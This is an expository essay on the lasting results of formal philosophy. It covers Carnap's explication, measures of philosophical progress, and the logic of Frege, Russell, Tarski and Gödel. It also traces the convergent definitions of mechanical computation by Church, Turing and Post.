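# Formal philosophy's lasting results in logic, probability, decision theory and social choice, and whether AI values can be formalized the same way

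## What counts as lasting progress in a field that runs no experiments?

Formal philosophy applies mathematics, chiefly logic and probability theory, to questions that philosophers first asked in ordinary language. What follows from what? How strongly should a person believe something, given the evidence? How should people choose when they cannot foresee the outcome, or when they disagree? The central step, formalization, is to restate such a question precisely enough that someone can prove or refute an answer. Many of these attempts found little use outside philosophy, but four grew into fields that mathematicians, computer scientists, statisticians and economists now teach and build on, although almost none of their results came from experiments.

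Modern logic is the mathematical study of valid inference, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The probability theory of rational belief treats belief as a matter of degree and describes how those degrees should fit together and change with new evidence. Expected-utility theory ranks options under uncertainty by the average value of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The theory of collective choice studies rules, such as voting rules, for turning many people's rankings of the options into one decision.

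Philosophers tend to bring up formal results when someone complains that their subject never settles anything. Liam Kofi Bright (2025) writes in *Learning From Four Analytic Philosophy Wins* that whenever he is gloomy about analytic philosophy, somebody reminds him of logic, and a few people add the work on probability. Philosophers deserve only part of the credit. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who did much to found the modern theory of belief and choice, were not professional philosophers, though de Finetti engaged with philosophers of his day and Savage thanked one of them, Rudolf Carnap, in his main book. Bright's list omits collective choice, where economists did most of the work on a question about fairness that political philosophers had long asked. The four fields also have a newer use, because anyone who trains an AI system has to specify in some form what it should pursue,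 and theories of belief, choice and voting are an obvious place to look for ways to do that.

### Axioms, theorems and advice

An axiom is a condition that a theory assumes at the start, and a theorem is a statement that someone has derived from the axioms by proof. A small example comes from the axioms of probability as Pettigrew (2020), in *Formal Methods*, sets them out. Write P(A) for a person's credence in A, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A tautology gets credence 1, a contradiction gets 0, and for any two propositions

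P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Let B be "not A". Since "A or not A" is a tautology, the left side equals 1. Since "A and not A" is a contradiction, the last term equals 0. So P(A) + P(not A) = 1, and anyone who satisfies the axioms and is 70% confident that it will rain is 30% confident that it won't.

Anyone who accepts the axioms and the logic used in the proof must accept that conclusion. But a sceptic can still ask why a person's beliefs should satisfy the axioms, which the proof does not explain. The claim that a rational person's credences satisfy them is a bridging premise, a further assumption needed to get from a theorem to an answer to a philosophical question.

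This bridging premise is normative, meaning that it concerns how people ought to reason. A descriptive claim concerns how they do reason, which can be very different. Suppose one person in a thousand has a certain disease, and a test detects 99% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. Of 100,000 people, 100 are ill and 99 of those test positive, while 999 of the 99,900 healthy people also test positive. A positive result therefore means about a 9% chance of illness. People who forget how rare the disease is become far more confident than that, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. An experiment that shows people making this error refutes probability theory as a description of how they think, but it doesn't directly refute the theory as an account of how they should think. This is one reason normative theories need some other kind of support.

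### Explication

Before anyone can prove a theorem about rational belief or valid inference, someone has to replace the everyday concept with an exact one. Carnap called this step explication and gave it a chapter of his *Logical Foundations of Probability* in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the philosopher first uses examples to make clear which use of a word is at issue. Alfred Tarski, the logician who defined truth for formal languages, was concerned with "true" as in "true sentence", not as in "true friend". The philosopher then introduces the exact replacement and gives rules for its use.

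The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives an example from astronomy. By 2006 astronomers had found several new bodies circling the sun and did not know whether to call them planets. The International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the sun, has enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Under this definition, eight of the nine familiar planets still counted as planets, but Pluto did not.

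Carnap wanted four things from a new concept, each a matter of degree: similarity to the old one, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. To be similar, the new concept need only work in most cases where people used the old one, and Carnap allowed "considerable differences". Exactness means explicit rules of use that connect the concept with others in a system. A fruitful concept lets people state many general laws or, in logic and mathematics, prove many theorems. This is why zoologists no longer count whales as fish. Cold-blooded vertebrates with gills have far more in common than animals that merely live in water, so a concept limited to them supports more general laws. Simplicity decides only between candidates that do equally well on the other three.

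Carnap's own worked case was confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. If a fair die is rolled, learning that the number is even raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3, so the evidence supports "six", although a six is still unlikely. It also lowers the probability of "not a six" from 5/6 to 2/3, so the evidence counts against that hypothesis, although it is still likely. Carnap defined two senses of confirmation, one for a rise in probability and one for a high probability. Evidence E *incrementally* confirms a hypothesis H when P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is greater than P(H). It *absolutely* confirms H when P(H | E) is above a fixed threshold, say 1/2.

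These definitions help solve a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel published in 1945, in which plausible assumptions about confirmation lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Here is a version with the die. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 20%, whatever the die does. Learning that the number is even raises the probability of "the number is even and it will rain" from 10% to 20%, so it confirms that conjunction. The conjunction entails that it will rain. It seems plausible that whatever confirms a claim also confirms what the claim entails, so the even number would confirm rain. The mistake, which is hard to see without exact definitions, is to switch between the two kinds of confirmation. The even number confirms the conjunction only incrementally, while the principle about entailment holds only for absolute confirmation.

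So explication can be useful, but nobody can prove that an explication is correct. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, point out that the relation between an informal concept and its replacement cannot be precise, because one of them is informal. They also find a tension between two of Carnap's criteria, fruitfulness and similarity, because a new concept has to differ from the old one to teach people something the old one could not. Carnap himself thought one should ask whether an explication was satisfactory for its purpose and whether a rival would serve better, since he saw little sense in asking whether it was right.

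The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that this was no way to solve a philosophical problem. Such problems arise with concepts people use outside science, and to lay down rules for a scientific concept instead is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many traditional problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that a problem that disappears when stated exactly was never a real one. This seems a good answer for the die. It is less persuasive for someone who wonders what she owes to other people, since her trouble does not obviously come from an ambiguous word.

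### Chalmers's measure: agreement on the big questions

David Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, proposed measuring how much a discipline has settled by its collective convergence to the truth on the big questions, with mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology as the benchmark. Big questions are those that people in the field would list as big, such as how mind and body are related or whether there is free will. The list should come from the start of the period being measured. Disagreement is a large part of what makes a question count as big today, so a list drawn up now would make any field look stuck. Convergence is the growth in agreement from the start of the period to its end, and it must be toward the truth because a field might also converge on a mistake. One possible measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the disagreement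 observed between pairs of respondents and D_e is the amount expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce.

Chalmers argues that philosophy has done much worse than the sciences by this standard. By his count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set in 1900 and partly solved seven more. Philosophers had not reached general agreement on any of the questions in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. This does not mean that philosophers have achieved nothing. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton note in *Thinking about Progress* that persistent disagreement is clearly an obstacle if progress means growing knowledge, but much less clearly one if it means, for instance, getting closer to the truth.

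Chalmers's explanation of the gap is more useful for judging formal work. Mathematicians and experimenters start from premises that nearly everyone accepts and reach surprising conclusions. Philosophers rarely manage this, because an opponent can usually deny one of their premises without giving up much. Nobody sensible denies a theorem, but getting from a theorem to a conclusion about knowledge or morality requires a bridging premise, and Chalmers thinks those premises are often about as controversial as the conclusions they are meant to support.

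Negative conclusions are easier to reach, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. When Chalmers informally asked philosophers for arguments that nearly everyone in the profession accepts, most of the suggestions were arguments against some fairly specific view. Mathematics is well suited to this kind of work. Pettigrew says that one of its uses in philosophy is to prove that no account of a subject can have all the features we would like, so people have to look for the second-best.

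Chalmers allows an exception for formal methods when the question is itself formal, as in the philosophy of mathematics and logic. The example is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which counted heavily against formalism, roughly the view that mathematics is the manipulation of symbols by rules, though modified versions still have defenders. Chalmers finds this kind of consensus much rarer in normative areas such as ethics and the theory of knowledge. Of the four fields, logic fits the exception best. The other three all include claims about what people ought to believe or choose, or about what a fair procedure is, so their bridging premises will probably meet more resistance.

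### The PhilPapers surveys

Some evidence about agreement among philosophers comes from two surveys by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. In November 2009 David Bourget and Chalmers sent thirty questions to about 2,000 philosophers in 99 leading, mostly analytic departments in North America, Europe and Australasia. About 47% replied. Each question offered two to four positions, and respondents could accept one, lean toward one, or choose an "other" answer, such as that the question was too unclear or that they did not know the issue. In Chalmers's summary, only the view that an external world exists and we can know about it had more than 80% support. On 23 of the thirty questions, the most popular position had less than 60%.

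The 2020 survey was broader. According to PhilPapers' *Target Population*, it covered 7,685 philosophers. Of these, 6,112 were regular faculty in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, in departments that grant a bachelor's degree and have at least four members. The other 1,573 worked elsewhere and had published in English. Bourget and Chalmers kept the original thirty questions, added seventy, and received complete responses from 1,785 people, or 23%. Because the population had changed, they also identified a group of departments comparable to those of 2009, and only that group's figures show how opinion changed. The headline percentages for 2009 also included people who skipped a question or did not know the issue, while those for 2020 left them out.

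Two surveys eleven years apart cannot show much about long-run convergence. Chalmers says one would want the same surveys for 1809 and 1909, and for physicists and chemists as well. A poll also cannot show who is right, but it can show whether specialists still disagree about a question that outsiders assume a theorem has settled.

### Bright's test: use by other people

Bright instead counts an idea as successful when people in other disciplines, or outside universities, have taken it up and credit it with helping their own work. He worries that any research community can train its members to admire what it already does, until they can no longer see weaknesses that would be obvious to an outsider. Outsiders have not had that training, so their interest is better evidence of success.

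An idea can count as a success for Bright even if it is false or philosophers disagree about it. He includes Karl Popper's falsifiability and Thomas Kuhn's paradigms because people everywhere use them, although, as he says, many philosophers of science think both have had more influence than they deserve. In modern logic, by contrast, classical logic comes close to textbook consensus among philosophers too. But Bright warns against claiming too much credit, because economists seem to have invented one branch of logic, dynamic epistemic logic, on their own in the 1970s.

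This is a blog post with a good deal of joking in it, and its test is rough, but the test picks up something that a poll of philosophers would miss. Popper's falsifiability would score badly on agreement among specialists, yet it scores very well on use. Philosophers largely agree that knowledge is more than justified true belief, but hardly anyone outside philosophy has needed that result. Since the two measures can give such different results, it is better to assess a claimed success on each measure separately than to give it a single grade.

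### Three questions for each case

The easiest test of progress to apply is whether anyone has proved a theorem, and software can now do much of the checking. Gödel left a formal argument for the existence of God, and the logician Dana Scott repaired an inconsistency in its premises. As Pettigrew recounts, Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo then used automated reasoning programs to show that Scott's premises are consistent with one another, and that the conclusion follows even in a weaker logic than Gödel's. But the argument has not brought philosophers to agree that God exists, and 73% of them accepted or leaned toward atheism in the 2009 survey.

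*Did people accept that the formal concept captures the informal one?* No proof can settle whether it does, so the evidence is the judgment of people who know both concepts. Most astronomers accepted the new definition of "planet", for example, without a proof that it was correct. Use by outsiders is some evidence of acceptance, but it can mislead, because a statistician may represent beliefs by probabilities for convenience and have no opinion on whether rational belief works that way.

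*Did the result answer the original philosophical question?* To judge this, one has to go back to the question as people put it before any formal theory existed, much as Chalmers takes the list of big questions from the start of the period. Otherwise it is easy to mistake a related question that suits the mathematics for the one people had asked. The answer may also be partial. A theorem can rule out one position but not its rivals, or show that several things people wanted cannot all be had together without settling which to give up.

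## How did logic turn the question of what follows from what into mathematics?

For most of the two thousand years before 1879, philosophers used Aristotle's syllogisms to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Aristotle worked with four forms of sentence: "All A are B", "No A are B", "Some A are B" and "Some A are not B". A syllogism draws a conclusion of one of these forms from two premises that share a term. For example, all whales are mammals, and all mammals are vertebrates, so all whales are vertebrates. The argument remains valid if other terms consistently replace "whales", "mammals" and "vertebrates", because its validity depends only on its form.

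Each of the four forms has room for only one "all", "no" or "some". This leaves out a great deal of ordinary reasoning, such as the following inference:

There is a book that every student has read. So every student has read some book.

The inference "Some book has been read by every student, so every student has read some book" is plainly valid. To fit it into Aristotle's forms, one has to write something like "Some books are things-every-student-has-read, so all students are readers-of-some-book". That has the form "Some A are B, so all C are D", which is invalid, since "Some dogs are brown, so all bankers are rich" has the same form. The original inference depends on words that are now inside the hyphenated terms, where Aristotle's rules do not apply.

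The reverse inference fails. Suppose the only students are Ana, who has read only *Emma*, and Ben, who has read only *Dracula*. Then every student has read some book, but there is no book that every student has read. A good theory has to explain why the inference works in only one direction.

### Frege's quantifiers

The German mathematician Gottlob Frege, in *Begriffsschrift* (1879), whose title means "concept writing", gave up the division of sentences into subject and predicate and borrowed the mathematical idea of a function and its argument. In "Hydrogen is lighter than carbon dioxide", one can replace "hydrogen" by "oxygen" or "nitrogen" and treat the rest as the function. One can equally treat "carbon dioxide" as the replaceable part. With both places open, what remains is a relation between two things, and a quantifier can then govern each place separately. In modern notation, ∀x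 means "for every x" and ∃y means "there is some y". The premise about the book becomes

∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y)))

and the conclusion becomes

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y))).

The only important difference between the premise and the conclusion is the order of the quantifiers. By the premise, there is a book b that every student has read. Any student s has therefore read b, so there is a book that s has read. Since s could be any student, every student has read some book. The premise does not follow from the conclusion, because each student may have read a different book.

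Frege's notation was a two-dimensional diagram of lines, which nobody else adopted. It had a basic sign for "every" but none for "some", and Kim (2020) points out that Frege never explained why. "Some" doesn't need its own sign, because "some student passed" is equivalent to "not every student failed to pass". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic* (2023), some scholars give a large share of the credit to contemporaries such as Charles Sanders Peirce and Ernst Schröder, and others doubt whether Frege's 1879 device was a quantifier in quite the modern sense.

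Frege wanted to know whether arithmetic rests on logic alone, so he needed proofs in which no step relied on an unstated intuition. Ordinary language was too imprecise for this, so he devised a new notation. He compared it to a microscope, which is far better than the eye for certain scientific purposes and useless for all others. Carnap, who attended Frege's lectures as a student, later took much the same view of explication.

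### Russell's paradox

Frege tried to carry out the plan in *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, published in two volumes in 1893 and 1903. One of its axioms, Basic Law V, implied that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. On 16 June 1902, when the second volume was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege that this leads to a contradiction.

Most sets are not members of themselves: the set of all teacups is not a teacup. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Then, for every set x,

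x ∈ R if and only if x ∉ x.

This holds for every set, so it holds for R:

R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R.

Either answer leads to a contradiction. In Frege's logic, as in classical logic today, any statement B follows from a contradiction. Suppose A and not-A are both true. From A it follows that A or B, and since A is also false, B must be true. One could therefore prove in Frege's system that 0 = 1. Frege hastily added an appendix with a weaker axiom, but this repair also failed.

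A well-known puzzle concerns a village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. The same reasoning shows that no such barber exists, but nobody finds this troubling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox*, W. V. Quine explained the difference by saying that people had an overwhelming presumption that the set exists and no such presumption about the barber.

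Russell's own solution was the theory of types, which he published in 1908 and developed with Alfred North Whitehead in *Principia Mathematica*. It sorts things into levels, with individuals at the bottom, then sets of individuals, then sets of those sets, and so on. A set may have members only from lower levels, so the condition "x is not a member of x" is not well formed. Ernst Zermelo, also in 1908, instead restricted which sets exist. Under his axiom of separation, a condition can only pick out members from a set A that already exists. One can still form the set of all members of A that are not members of themselves, but Russell's argument now shows only that this set is not a member of A. Since A could be any set, the argument that produced a contradiction in Frege's system proves in Zermelo's that no set contains everything.

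The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2024), in *Russell's Paradox*, judges that the paradox destroyed Frege's view of mathematics but not the logic he had built it on, which survives as today's predicate calculus. Later logicians found that Frege's derivation of arithmetic still works if Basic Law V is replaced with the principle that two collections have the same number when their members can be paired off one to one. Frege's original question, whether arithmetic is part of logic, then depends on whether that principle belongs to logic, which the derivation doesn't settle.

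### Tarski on truth and consequence

Frege's rules let people derive conclusions, but a list of rules does not explain why they are good or show that none is missing. Doing so requires a separate account of validity, which involves truth, and truth has a paradox of its own. The sentence "This sentence is not true" is true exactly when it is not true.

Tarski's answer, published in Polish in 1933, was to define truth for one formal language at a time, and to give the definition in a different and richer language. A satisfactory definition had to imply, for each sentence, an equivalence such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". The difficulty is that there are infinitely many sentences, and their parts, such as "x has read y", are neither true nor false until somebody specifies x and y. So Tarski first defined when an assignment of objects to the variables *satisfies*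 a formula:

- It satisfies Read(x, y) if the object assigned to x has read the object assigned to y.
- It satisfies "not A" if it does not satisfy A, and "A and B" if it satisfies both.
- It satisfies ∀x A if every assignment that differs from it at most in the object for x satisfies A.

A sentence with no unbound variables is true if every assignment satisfies it. Tarski also turned the liar paradox into a theorem, as Zermelo had done with Russell's paradox. The language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because if it could, one could construct a version of "This sentence is not true" within it.

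In 1936 Tarski used these tools to define logical consequence. In the modern version, an interpretation specifies a domain of objects, which object each name refers to, and which objects each predicate applies to. A conclusion follows from some premises if every interpretation that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true. An interpretation that makes the premises true and the conclusion false is called a countermodel. Ana, Ben and their two novels form a countermodel to the reversed inference about the book.

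This definition keeps the meanings of words such as "every", "some" and "not" fixed while the meanings of other words vary. Tarski said he knew of no sharp way to decide which words to keep fixed. The choice matters because "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid only if "water" and "H₂O" keep their meanings.

### The completeness theorem

To apply Tarski's definition directly, one would have to examine every possible interpretation, including those with infinite domains of every size. A proof, by contrast, is a finite list of lines that anyone can check mechanically. In a doctoral thesis of 1929, Gödel showed that for first-order logic, in which quantifiers range over objects but not over properties, the two agree exactly:

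a conclusion follows from some premises if and only if there is a proof of it from them.

One direction, soundness, is easy, because each rule leads from truths only to truths. The other direction is Gödel's completeness theorem. If the conclusion can't be proved from the premises, then the premises and the negation of the conclusion are consistent, meaning that no contradiction can be derived from them. Gödel showed how to build, from any consistent set of sentences, an interpretation that makes them all true. Here that interpretation is a countermodel to the argument, and its objects can be the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

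The result does not extend to second-order logic, where quantifiers also range over properties. No sound system of mechanical rules proves everything that is valid there. Leitgeb (2009), in *Logic in General Philosophy of Science*, lists both results among the overwhelming successes of logical analysis. The Vienna Circle, a group of science-minded philosophers that included Carnap, had just such results in mind, though Leitgeb grants that it could not claim them as its own.

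### Can a theorem match an informal concept?

Gödel's theorem connects two exact concepts, and neither is obviously what people meant by "valid" before they studied logic. One reason to doubt that Tarski's concept matches the ordinary one is that his domains are sets, and no set contains everything. An argument might therefore have no countermodel among Tarski's interpretations and yet fail when "every" covers everything there is.

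The logician Georg Kreisel found a way to remove this doubt. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces the argument to a 1967 paper by Kreisel, and the clearest presentation is in Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*. The informal concept is validity in virtue of form. An argument is valid in this sense if, whatever things the world contains and however one reinterprets the names and predicates, its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. This leaves open how large the world might be and what sorts of collection count. Kreisel's argument has three steps, for first-order arguments without an identity sign:

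1. *If there is a proof, the argument is valid.* Each rule preserves truth however one reinterprets the words, and a chain of such steps does so too.
2. *If the argument is valid, it has no countermodel in the natural numbers.* People may be unsure about enormous collections, but if they can read an argument as being about ordinary numbers, with true premises and a false conclusion, then it is not valid in virtue of its form.
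3. *If the argument has no countermodel in the natural numbers, there is a proof.* This follows from Gödel's construction, which turns the absence of a proof into a countermodel made of numbers.

The steps form a circle, so all three concepts apply to exactly the same arguments. This reasoning doesn't work for most vague concepts. For example, every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet, but no theorem shows that every man over five feet is also over seven.

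The mathematician Timothy Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, objects that only the reasoning about exact concepts is mathematics, and that the claims linking them to the informal concept are not. That seems right, so Kreisel's argument still needs bridging premises. But he replaced a large and doubtful one, that validity is what Tarski defined, with two smaller ones that are very hard to deny.

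The philosopher Hartry Field went further and took the argument to show that Tarski's definition fits the intuitive notion of validity. Smith thinks there is no single intuitive notion. On the definition above, "It is raining and it is not raining" entails that the moon is made of cheese, since the premise is never true, but many people think a premise has to be relevant to the conclusion. Somebody has to choose one of these ways of thinking about validity before the squeezing argument can begin. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes raise a related worry about Aristotle's syllogisms, which logicians can interpret using several different classes of mathematical structure. They argue that without criteria for which class is adequate, it is doubtful that squeezing arguments can bridge the gap between informal and technical validity.

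Even so, Kreisel's argument goes beyond what Carnap expected of an explication. Making the concept only partly precise is enough to settle which arguments it covers, so people have no further choice to make.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Hilbert's programme

Zermelo's axioms blocked Russell's paradox, but they could still have contained other contradictions. The mathematician Henri Poincaré complained that Zermelo had built a wall against troublemakers from outside without asking whether there were any inside. In the 1920s Hilbert proposed to settle such doubts for good by putting all of classical mathematics into a formal system and then proving that no derivation in it ends in a contradiction. The proof would be "finitary", using only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, so that even a sceptic about infinite sets could accept it.

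Gödel published two theorems in 1931 that bear on this plan. Let T be a consistent formal theory that proves the basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers, and whose axioms can be listed by a mechanical procedure. Turing machines later made this last condition exact.

*First incompleteness theorem.* There is a sentence in the language of T such that T proves neither the sentence nor its negation.

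*Second incompleteness theorem.* If T also includes the usual principle of mathematical induction, T does not prove Con(T), the arithmetical sentence that expresses that T is consistent.

The first theorem appears here in the form that J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, which assumes only consistency. Gödel's original version was weaker because it needed a somewhat stronger assumption.

The proof starts by giving every formula and every proof a code number, so that claims about proofs become claims about numbers. One formula, U(x), means "if you take the formula with code number x and put the number x in place of its variable, the result has no proof in T". This formula has its own code number, u, and G is the sentence U(u). G therefore means that putting u in place of the variable in the formula with code number u gives a sentence with no proof in T. That formula is U(x), so the resulting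 sentence is G itself. So G is true exactly when G has no proof in T.

Suppose T did prove G. That proof would have a code number, and T can verify any particular calculation, so T would also prove that G has a proof. This amounts to proving the negation of G, so T would be inconsistent. Hence, if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. T does not prove the negation of G either, provided that everything T proves about numbers is true. The trick is closely related to Russell's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by the philosopher Saul Kripke in which the unprovable sentence is roughly "'Unprovable of itself' is unprovable of itself". Unlike Russell's paradox, this leads to no contradiction, because a sentence can be both true and unprovable.

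The second theorem follows from carrying out the reasoning of the last paragraph inside T, which gives a proof in T of "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which it doesn't, so T cannot prove Con(T). Adding G to T as a new axiom does not make the theory complete, because the enlarged theory has an unprovable sentence of its own.

Incompleteness doesn't conflict with the completeness theorem, despite the names. Completeness means that the rules of first-order logic are enough to derive whatever follows from given axioms. Incompleteness means that no manageable list of axioms settles every question of arithmetic.

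The second theorem seriously undermined Hilbert's programme. If finitary reasoning fits inside ordinary arithmetic, as most logicians believe, then it cannot prove even that arithmetic is consistent, let alone set theory. Gödel was cautious at first, writing in 1931 that there might be finitary proofs that the formal system could not express. Others pursued more modest goals. Gerhard Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent in 1936, using elementary methods plus one principle of induction along an infinite ordering, which ordinary arithmetic cannot justify. In the 1980s Stephen Simpson argued for a partial version of the programme. Much of standard analysis and algebra needs only a weak theory, and finitary reasoning can show that this theory is consistent if a much more elementary arithmetic is.

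Gödel's theorems refuted a definite plan, but they did not settle what philosophers should believe about mathematics instead. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, only 6% of those who answered the question on the foundations of mathematics accepted or leaned toward formalism. Logicism, the descendant of Frege's view, had 12%, and the most popular listed position had 21%.

### Necessity

A later success came almost entirely from philosophers. By the 1930s C. I. Lewis had set out several competing systems of axioms for "necessarily" and "possibly", but it was hard to say what the differences between them meant. For example, the systems differed on whether something that is necessary is necessarily necessary.

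Kripke, who published a first completeness theorem for modal logic in 1959, made the question tractable. His semantics uses a collection of worlds and specifies which worlds are possible from each one. "Necessarily A" is true at a world if A is true at every world possible from it. Different axioms match different conditions on this relation. The axiom "if necessarily A, then A" is guaranteed to hold exactly when every world is possible from itself. "If necessarily A, then necessarily necessarily A" is guaranteed to hold when, if a second world is possible from a first and a third is possible from the second, the third is also possible from the first.

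Computer scientists now use the same structures to check programs, with machine states in place of worlds. But Bright warns in *Learning From Four Analytic Philosophy Wins* that medieval logicians had already studied much of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Philosophers still disagree about what possible worlds are. In a 2020 survey, 55% of those who answered took them to be abstract, 5% took them to be concrete, and 30% thought there were none.

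### Which logic is correct?

The PhilPapers surveys show less agreement on classical logic than Bright's remark about textbook consensus suggests. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* reports that in 2009, 52% of respondents accepted or leaned toward classical logic, 15% favoured a non-classical logic, and 33% gave some other answer. In comparable departments in 2020, the figures were 40%, 17% and 43%. Support for classical logic fell by 12 points, while support for non-classical logic rose by only 2. Survey design may explain part of the change, since the 2020 survey made it easier to choose both options, and the comparison counts those answers as "other". In the whole 2020 survey, 54% chose classical logic and 26% chose non-classical, including some who chose both.

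The question did not specify what the logic was for. A philosopher may use classical logic in every proof and still doubt that it is the only correct account of valid inference.

One serious rival to classical logic is intuitionistic logic, which grew out of the work of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. The difference between them shows in a short proof that there are irrational numbers a and b such that aᵇ is rational. Let s be √2 raised to the power √2. Either s is rational or it is not. If it is, take a and b both to be √2. If it is not, take a = s and b = √2, and then aᵇ = √2² = 2.

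The proof does not reveal which pair is the right one. Brouwer held that mathematical objects exist only if somebody can construct them, so a proof of existence has to provide an example, or at least a method for finding one. On this view, to assert "A or B" one has to be able to establish A or establish B. The law of excluded middle, "A or not A", then has no general justification, because for many statements nobody can do either. (Other proofs do give an explicit pair, so the intuitionist's complaint here is about the argument and not its conclusion.)

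A classical logician replies that s is either rational or irrational whether or not anybody can find out which, and that without excluded middle many standard theorems become weaker or harder to prove. This dispute is about what truth in mathematics consists in, the kind of question formal logic might have seemed to replace. It also affects Kreisel's argument. An intuitionist rejects the first step because classical proof systems prove "A or not A", which is not valid on the intuitionist's understanding.

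The two sides largely agree about the mathematics of both systems. Gödel showed in 1933 that every theorem of classical arithmetic becomes a theorem of intuitionistic arithmetic if you replace "A or B" with "not both not-A and not-B", and "there is an x" with "not every x fails to". They can therefore say exactly which inferences they disagree about. Both logics also have practical uses. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, is based on a type theory whose core is constructive. Mathematicians who want excluded middle get it by adding an axiom.

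Carnap concluded in 1934 that no logic is right or wrong, and that people should be free to adopt whichever one suits their purpose as long as they state its rules clearly. This tolerance fits the way mathematicians and computer scientists work. But anyone who compares two logics has to reason in some logic, and which one they use can affect their conclusion. For example, the usual proofs of Gödel's completeness theorem depend on excluded middle.

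## Why did everyone accept one definition of mechanical computation?

In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide, in finitely many operations, whether any formula of first-order logic is valid. They called this the main problem of mathematical logic, and logicians still call it the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". By Gödel's completeness theorem, a formula is valid exactly when it has a proof, so the procedure would also decide which formulas have proofs.

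Anyone who lists all possible proofs will eventually find one for any valid formula. But if the formula is not valid, the search never ends, and the person searching never learns whether to give up. A decision procedure would remove this uncertainty, and Hilbert's group also hoped to use it to establish that mathematics is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, Heinrich Behmann, a member of the group, compared it to the philosophers' stone. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy expected that nobody would find such a procedure and thought this very fortunate, since having one would put mathematicians out of work.

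Logicians already had procedures for parts of the problem. In 1915 Leopold Löwenheim had given one for formulas whose predicates apply to one thing at a time, such as "x is a student" but not "x has read y". Logicians could give such procedures without a theory of what a procedure is, because anyone can see that the method is mechanical. They needed a theory to prove that no procedure exists, because that claim covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. John von Neumann suspected in 1927 that the general problem had no solution, but wrote that there was no clue how to prove it.

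An exact definition of a mechanical, or "effective", procedure was still missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the informal concept. An effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions and produces its result in finitely many steps. A person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, and needs no insight or ingenuity. This last condition is the hard one to make precise.

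### Four definitions

The American logician Alonzo Church proposed a definition in two forms. In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (Church 1936), he identified the effectively calculable functions of positive integers with those definable in the lambda calculus, a notation in which all calculation is substitution. The number 2 is written λab.a(a(b)), which means "given a and b, apply a to b twice", and 3 is written λab.a(a(a(b))). The function that adds one is λnab.a(n(a, b)). Applying it to 2 replaces n with 2, which gives λab.a(2(a, b)). Since 2(a, b) is a(a(b)), the result is λab.a(a(a(b))), which is 3.

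Church's other form used recursive functions, which Gödel had defined in lectures at Princeton in 1934, following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. A function is recursive if some finite set of equations determines its value for every input, using only two kinds of step: putting numbers for variables, and replacing equals by equals. For addition, let S(x) be the next number after x. Two equations are enough:

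x + 1 = S(x)

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

Since 2 is S(1), they give 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2)) = 4.

Alan Turing, then a young mathematician at Cambridge, described an imaginary machine instead. In Turing (1936), *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the machine has a paper tape divided into squares and a finite number of internal states. At each step it scans one square. A fixed table then determines, from the state and the scanned symbol, what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next. A machine with two states can print 010101… for ever: in the first state it prints 0, moves right and changes to the second, where it prints 1, moves right and changes back. (Turing's own version had four states, because it left every other square free for rough work.)

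About five months after Turing submitted his paper, Emil Post, working independently in the United States, submitted one with nearly the same idea. Post imagined a worker facing an endless row of boxes, who can mark a box, erase a mark, move one box left or right, and check whether the current box is marked.

All four definitions describe the same functions. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved this for the lambda calculus and recursive functions, and Turing extended the result to his machines in an appendix. He showed that a machine can compute any function the lambda calculus can define by describing one that writes out all the formulas that substitution can produce from a given formula until it reaches the answer. To prove the converse, he coded a machine's entire state, including its tape, as a single number. Each step of the machine is then a function from numbers to numbers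 that the lambda calculus can define, and repeating that function reproduces the whole computation.

### What the agreement proved

Church cited the agreement between his two definitions as evidence that they were general enough. The evidence grew stronger as logicians' further definitions, and later programming languages, each turned out to cover the same functions. People with such different starting points would be unlikely to keep arriving at the same functions if the first definition had been arbitrary.

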